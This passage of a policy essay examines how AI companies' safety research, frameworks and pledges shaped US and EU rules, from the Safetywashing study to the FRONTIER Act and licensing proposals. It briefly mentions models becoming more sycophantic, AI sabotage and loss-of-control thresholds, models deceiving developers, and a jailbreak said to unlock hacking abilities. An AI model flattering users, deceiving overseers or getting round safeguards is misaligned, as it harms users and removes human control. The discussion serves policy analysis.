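If companies prefer alignment research that improves their products, some of what they call safety may simply be progress in capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. The team, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave 26 chat models a set of capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on the same scale and combined them into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%.

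They then checked whether the models' scores on safety tests rose with that number, by comparing how the two ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that the more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Capability tests typically had a correlation of about 68% with each other, and the team treated anything below 40% as low.

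| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers in a conversation suit human preferences | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to another model's | 62% |
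| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions differ little between social groups | 33% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | It avoids stereotypes when it lacks information | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

A developer could therefore improve its results on the standard alignment tests by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends it. Their results lend some support to Dai's complaint about product development in disguise. The bottom row is relevant to GPT-4o because it shows that more capable models were more sycophantic. A company would therefore have to work on sycophancy separately from scaling up, and Chatbot Arena, which rewards whatever users like, could easily encourage it.

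The study's models are small by the standards of late 2026. Its correlations compare different models, so they do not show that a particular alignment technique fails to make a given model safer. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a test good. Still, if many alignment papers describe ordinary product improvements, then counts of company papers overstate how much companies spend on safety. That would weaken both the companies' claims about their own safety work and the critics' claim that in-house alignment absorbs the effort.

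None of these studies separates the effect of the framing from the effects of money and access. That would require comparing companies with similar models and budgets whose staff disagreed about where the danger lies. Interpretability research provides a hint of the framing's effect. Delaney and colleagues thought this work would bring little credit with customers and only indirect commercial benefits, yet it made up nearly a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote 12 of them. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than ordinary corporate incentives. They also note that all three companies had reducing large-scale AI risks among their founding motives. The framing may have had its greatest effect by persuading worried people to start AI companies and others to join them.

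### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an "automated alignment researcher", the AI that its superalignment plan called for. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because OpenAI went on buying computing power, the team's share of the total would have shrunk each year even if the company had kept its promise.

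The team used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons did in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In another project, it used a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model often outperformed its supervisor, though not on every task.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, once both leaders had left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. According to Delaney and colleagues, Leike then joined Anthropic to continue research on using AI for safety work.

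Critics can fairly say that OpenAI got good publicity from the promise and that nobody outside the company could enforce it. But the episode also counts against the research claim. In 2023, when the misalignment framing was at its height, it brought OpenAI talented people and an impressive announcement, while most of the computing power apparently went to other things.

The idea of automating alignment research has lasted longer than the team did. Delaney and colleagues expected AI systems to do more safety research over time, and thought companies would benefit most because they can use their best models before anyone else. If they are right, the companies' lead over universities will grow for reasons unrelated to how people describe AI risk.

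### People and money outside the companies

By one rough count from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety, some 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. About 90 of the technical staff were at frontier developers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These figures are estimates, many of them based on organisations' websites. The company figures are probably too low, because product teams also do much of the companies' work on human feedback. The university figures may be too low as well. The count listed 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put the number at 18. Even if the true company figure were several times higher, a large part of the field would still work elsewhere.

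The growth of policy work is harder for the critics to explain. An earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 people in technical work and 100 in everything else, so the technical side had doubled while the policy side had grown fivefold. If worry about misalignment pulled people toward in-house fixes, the technical side should have grown faster. Part of the rise in policy work comes from new public bodies, such as the European AI Office, and from groups with other concerns, such as the AI Now Institute. Some organisations on the 2025 list may also have been left out of the earlier one. But some of the increase came from people who had worked on alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from the technical list to the policy list when it turned from research to advocacy.

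Technical work is gaining ground by a different measure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces how the field's research directions began and spread. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events it lists for 2005 to 2013 but only 6% for 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%, with Anthropic the best-connected organisation. The count covers jobs rather than ideas, so both trends can be real. Technical research may increasingly centre on Anthropic while more people work on regulating companies like it.

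Charities pay for much of the work outside the companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published by the funding platform Manifund, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. It estimates $60 million and $350 million for Longview Philanthropy. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and it may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. The total for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants. The grants pay for courses and policy work as well as alignment research.

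Some recipients of outside funding do the same kind of research as the companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Governments also give grants for alignment research. Frontier developers do not routinely report their own spending on it, so it is unclear how the outside funding compares.

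Outside money is not always independent of the companies, either. One of the largest new funders in the bulletin is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and, by the bulletin's estimate, will give $250 million in 2026. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its grants will grow or shrink with the value of the company whose risks the recipients study.

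## How company safety rules became the model for public rules

The critics also claim that the misalignment framing leads lawmakers to rely on measures the companies run. Most public rules for frontier developers do rely on such measures, and these rules resemble documents that the companies wrote first.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published one of the first company safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

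The developer first defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The developer then evaluates its models for that ability, and the framework calls for particular safeguards if a model has it. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests), rewards people who find ways around them, and takes measures against theft of the model's weights. Finally, the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough for it to keep training the model or to release it.

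Anthropic makes all of these decisions. It has a lot of discretion in the evaluations, because "significant help" has no natural unit, and Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even its most precise threshold, for models that speed up AI research, depends on its judgement, because it applies once Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

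Two of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concern misuse by people who want weapons. Only the threshold for sabotage by an AI system is mainly about misalignment, so fear of misaligned models can't be the whole reason companies adopted frameworks. A framework suits any danger that a developer can look for in a model, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about treating safety as a property of the model applies better to frameworks.

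### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reports in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry list on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound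 by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But it withdrew the pledge before it ever had to pause, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it from doing so. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

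In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports explain, with some redactions, why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the company aims to have independent experts review the reports. Outsiders learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they used to, but they still have no say in what it does. The company can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and it had issued three further versions by the end of May.

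Anthropic offers a good reply to the critics in the same document, where it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. So a company worried about misalignment concluded that its in-house rules needed an external constraint, although it gives up much less by recommending one than by keeping a pledge to pause.

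### Promises in Washington and duties in Brussels

The first rules the US government asked frontier developers to follow were also promises. In 2023 fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights and to share safety research. Biden's executive order of October 2023 "built on" these commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), and in June 2026 he created a voluntary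 review of new models instead.

The companies faced no penalty for breaking their 2023 promises, and they kept them unevenly. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* puts average compliance at 53%. The companies did fairly well on testing their own models by attacking them (62%) and badly on protecting model weights (17%, with 11 of 16 companies scoring zero). The 17% figure may be too low, because outsiders can score only what they can see and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security.

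GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish a framework. The AI Act obliges companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter write their own frameworks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, evaluate their models and report to the Commission's AI Office.

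Signing the Code is optional, and Meta refused. The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe therefore enforces from outside measures that each company largely designs. If Anthropic had made its pledge to pause under the Code, it could still have proposed dropping the pledge, but it would have had to justify the change to an office that can fine it.

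### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee these measures.

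Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company can therefore choose its controls, its auditor and the auditor's tests. No official can check the results or punish a company that does nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

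Of all these rules, the accord fits the critics' prediction best. It aims for companies to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended" and that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which is the misalignment framing almost word for word. The companies supply nearly all of the remedy. But Trump had opposed binding rules on AI since his first day back in office, and it is hard to imagine him signing a stricter accord if the companies had described the danger as fraud or monopoly. The framing probably influenced what the companies promised more than whether anyone could enforce those promises. The signers also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

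### Evaluators who enter by invitation

The accord's promise of outside scrutiny depends on a practice that the companies had adopted only that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to do the same.

There is a good case for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the nearly finished model would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument answers much of the objection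 that safety tests ignore a model's surroundings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it also chose Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

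The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports and would redact only confidential information, but a company's trade secrets can include facts a reader needs to judge the risk.

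METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already run into these problems when they investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days there and needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Financial auditors can also worry about losing a client, but the law requires companies that sell shares to the public to hire an auditor.

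On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. As with Anthropic's pledge to pause, outsiders could complain but could not make the company keep its promise.

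### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would turn many of these promises into duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026. It grew out of a longer draft they published in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, also calls for transparency reports and outside audits, but it came out only days before the draft, so the legislators are unlikely to have copied it.

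The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "large" frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer is large if it has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each developer identifies its own risk thresholds and decides whether its models exceed them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these requirements could be demanding or trivial.

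An outside auditor then checks each year whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give auditors access to staff and unredacted records, though it may restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons. Because the audit tests only whether a developer follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

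The bill adds a better check for the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They must hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The organisation reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless it had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a reason to be strict that it would not have if it depended only on its client's goodwill.

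Under its standard, however, risk reduction is "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the question Anthropic asks itself in its Risk Reports. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk. OpenAI's proposal has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal's evaluations, comparable reports and audits all rested on prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated.

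Developers would have 72 hours to tell the government about a "critical safety incident", which includes losing control of a model, theft of its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers that break these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

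If the bill had been law in February 2026, Anthropic could probably still have dropped its pledge to pause. But it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, and a verifier could have objected that the new policy was inadequate. So the critics are right that the bill lets developers decide much of what their safety rules say, but it does not leave enforcement to them as well.

The critics are more concerned about the bill's limits on state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier models. The summary lists the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as examples of such laws. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting children and their rules for businesses that use AI. The families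 suing OpenAI could therefore presumably continue their lawsuits. They might need to, because the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours. The bill was still in committee in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), legislators had not agreed by early December on whether federal rules should override state ones.

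### Safety cases, and what older regulators add

Defenders of these rules can say that other regulators also start with the company's evidence. Drug companies run the trials of their own medicines, aircraft manufacturers test their own aircraft, and British nuclear operators write the argument that their plants are safe. Nobody else knows the product well enough to produce this evidence, so a law isn't weak just because OpenAI would write its own framework.

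The nuclear operator's document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An AI developer might claim, for example, that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. It would support that claim with narrower ones, such as that the model lacks some essential knowledge or that classifiers block the relevant requests, and give evidence for each, so that a reader can challenge any step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

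Feakins and his colleagues, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, argue that safety cases for AI have lost much of what made the method useful. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system retires. AI researchers mostly write one for a finished model, arguing that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. For AI, the equivalent would include choosing training methods that limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or considering before training whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

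Feakins and colleagues also found weak arguments. One template goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why those results are enough. Safety engineers worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers test rigorously and that the field is new. Their comparison with engines has limits, because engineers choose what each part of an engine does, while the developer of a neural network trains it and then has to find out what it has learned. That may explain why AI safety cases rely so heavily on tests at the end of development, but it also makes those tests less reassuring.

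Regulators in older industries do more than review the evidence a company gives them. Medicines regulators often discuss with a company in advance what a trial must show, and the US Food and Drug Administration obtains the data on individual patients and repeats the analysis. Aviation regulators publish standards that every manufacturer must meet, so manufacturers don't set their own. Nuclear inspectors are public employees and keep visiting a plant for as long as it runs. All three kinds of regulator can also refuse approval. American frontier AI developers face no comparable federal oversight, although the FRONTIER Act would add some through minimum requirements and licensed verifiers. The EU's AI Office has more authority than any American body, but companies still propose the thresholds.

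Part of the difference is that the older regulators have had decades to develop standards, often after disasters, while Anthropic cannot yet say which tests its own models will have to pass. If a legislature had written a test into law in 2023, every frontier model would now pass it. Regulators with plenty of authority can also rely too much on the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, including approving a flight-control system that contributed to two fatal crashes. An AI regulator would start with far fewer specialists than the FAA had, and would have to compete for them with the companies it regulated.

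## Licensing: permission to train or release a model

A licence for frontier models would work much like the approval a new medicine needs before sale. Developers would legally need a public body's permission to train or release certain models. A developer could do everything it thought necessary to make a model safe and still be refused permission to release it.

Some of the first people to propose licences for AI feared losing control of it, and several worked for companies that would have to apply. This is not what we would expect if the misalignment framing led people toward fixes inside companies, since those who held it should then have had little interest in licences.

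### What an applicant would have to show

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave one of the fullest early descriptions of licensing. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and policy researchers. They thought future models might evade human control through deception, carry out damaging cyberattacks or help amateurs make biological weapons. They did not expect companies to regulate themselves well enough to prevent these harms.

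They considered fining developers that broke safety rules, but a fine comes after the violation, while a licence lets the government check beforehand. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show before release that it had met a set of safety standards. The standards would require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability (how reliably the model does what its developer or users intend). The developer would also have to let outside experts examine the model, choose safeguards to match the risk, and prepare to reassess the model after release.

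A development licence would come earlier. The developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of a new training run before starting it. Anderljung and colleagues thought such a licence might be necessary because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use models internally before they sell them. Some laws already regulate research at this stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who work with the most dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

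The Hugging Face breach supports their argument, because one of the models involved was unreleased and a deployment licence would have come too late. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to a developer's internal use of its models.

Legislators would also have to define which models need a licence. Models with dangerous capabilities are the obvious candidates, but developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. An unsatisfied agency could refuse permission, though Anderljung and colleagues expected that it would often allow a release with extra safeguards. It could also revoke a licence if the developer stopped complying, as financial regulators can with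 banks.

They wrote that only the riskiest activities justified licensing, and only if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

### Altman's proposal and the bills that followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for something similar. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him proposing an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, praised him afterwards. According to AIwire (2023), some AI experts applauded the idea and others disdained it.

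That September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations, a wider group than frontier developers. The framework also called for allowing private lawsuits against AI companies and limiting the transfer of technology to hostile countries. The senators asked for both licensing and liability, which counts against the crowding-out claim. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but Congress never enacted the framework.

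Most of the proposals from 2026 would instead give the government a power to block models. A developer could go ahead unless the government intervened, whereas a licence would make it wait for approval. A slow agency would therefore let a model out instead of keeping it off the market.

A bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026 seems to be of this kind. The negotiators were two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) outlined the bill in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and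 the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

The negotiators had not published a text, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a dispute over who would run the safety tests. In early December, AP still found no consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include.

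Anthropic has drafted an AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could stop a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

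Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want something much closer to a full licence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying each one. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation, and decision-makers who did so recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

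| Proposal | May a developer go ahead without permission? | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | No | An independent oversight body | Left for a later bill |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Apparently yes | The government, subject to challenge in court | The model is unsafe |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
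| Anthropic's draft | Yes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Risk of over $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, from three named causes |
| Sanders-Casar bill | No | A new federal department | Failure to meet its safety requirements, or superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders go further than the Senate draft in one respect. They could cover a model's development and the developer's internal use of it, as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

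The motives behind these bills don't fit the critics' claim about rules very well. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which mainly involve misuse, and his group preferred a power to block. Sanders told the Senate that many experts say people cannot control this technology, and he proposed the strictest licence. Two politicians are a small sample, and they would probably disagree about regulating any industry. But if fear of uncontrollable AI made legislators content with company safety policies, Sanders would be a surprising exception.

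The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, along with liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

The US government stopped the use of two frontier models in June 2026 without using any of these laws. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order creating a voluntary review of new models. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, that week.

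The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and feared that it gave users of Fable the hacking abilities of Mythos. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) that the tip came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models but is also a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company had seen, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models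 could find them without a jailbreak.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. An external constraint had again led to work inside the company, but this time the government and Anthropic had settled the terms in private.

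The order's legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

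Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticised the government for publishing neither the order nor its reasons, which left other developers unable to tell which faults might lead to the same treatment. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The article argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private orders to one company at a time.

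OpenAI had a similar but milder experience when, at the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, and CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's objection to "the government picking the customers."

The order shows that an outside limit on release can work quickly, even under a president who opposes most AI regulation. The misalignment framing had little to do with it, since the fear was that people would misuse a model whose safeguards had failed. Anthropic objected to the procedure and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair, transparent law. Anthropic's own draft bill would probably have protected the company from this order, because a few minor vulnerabilities would be unlikely to persuade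 a judge that $1 billion in damage was coming.

### Whether licences protect large companies

The main argument against licensing is that it protects large firms from competitors, an effect called entrenchment. Several AI researchers made this charge in 2023, soon after Altman's testimony. Andrew Ng accused large companies of stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Ng's investment fund starts AI companies and Meta was then releasing open-weight models.

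Part of the argument is about fixed costs. A developer needs lawyers, security staff and testers to satisfy an agency, and many of these costs are the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. As an illustration, suppose that compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it much:

| Yearly revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue |
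|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% |

The smallest company could hardly survive this, while the largest would barely notice it.

If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smallest company pays nothing, which addresses most of the complaint about start-ups. But a company just above the threshold still pays a hundred times the share of its revenue that the giant pays. A company just below the threshold has a reason to stay there, or to sell itself to a larger firm that has already paid for compliance.

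Revenue may also be the wrong thing to compare with the compliance cost. Few companies with $50 million in revenue train frontier models, and those that do rely on investors' money. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company with that revenue only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A $20 million compliance cost would be 6% of its average yearly development spending, which is substantial but bearable. Anthropic's draft would exempt most small firms but cover a company with little revenue if it trained very large models and spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The same cost would be less than 2% of that company's research budget. The entrenchment argument is therefore weakest for companies at the frontier, where the price of computing power already keeps most competitors out.

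A threshold does less to prevent regulatory capture. An agency short of specialists might hire its staff from frontier developers, depend on their tests and write standards around the methods they already use. A newcomer with a different method would then have to prove that the method is safe to people trained in the old one. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this danger and suggested involving many interest groups in rule-making, using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making former regulators wait before working for the companies they regulated. They also accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms even if the agency has enough expertise.

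Agencies can go wrong in ways other than capture. In June, officials were suspected of being too harsh on one company for reasons of their own. A licensing agency would have more opportunities to do this than a court, because it could delay an application without ever having to justify a refusal.

Licensing would be hardest on open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off when a regulator withdraws permission, as Anthropic did. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. A cautious agency might therefore refuse to license open-weight models above some level of capability. That would hurt small companies that build products on those models, even if the companies themselves didn't need a licence.

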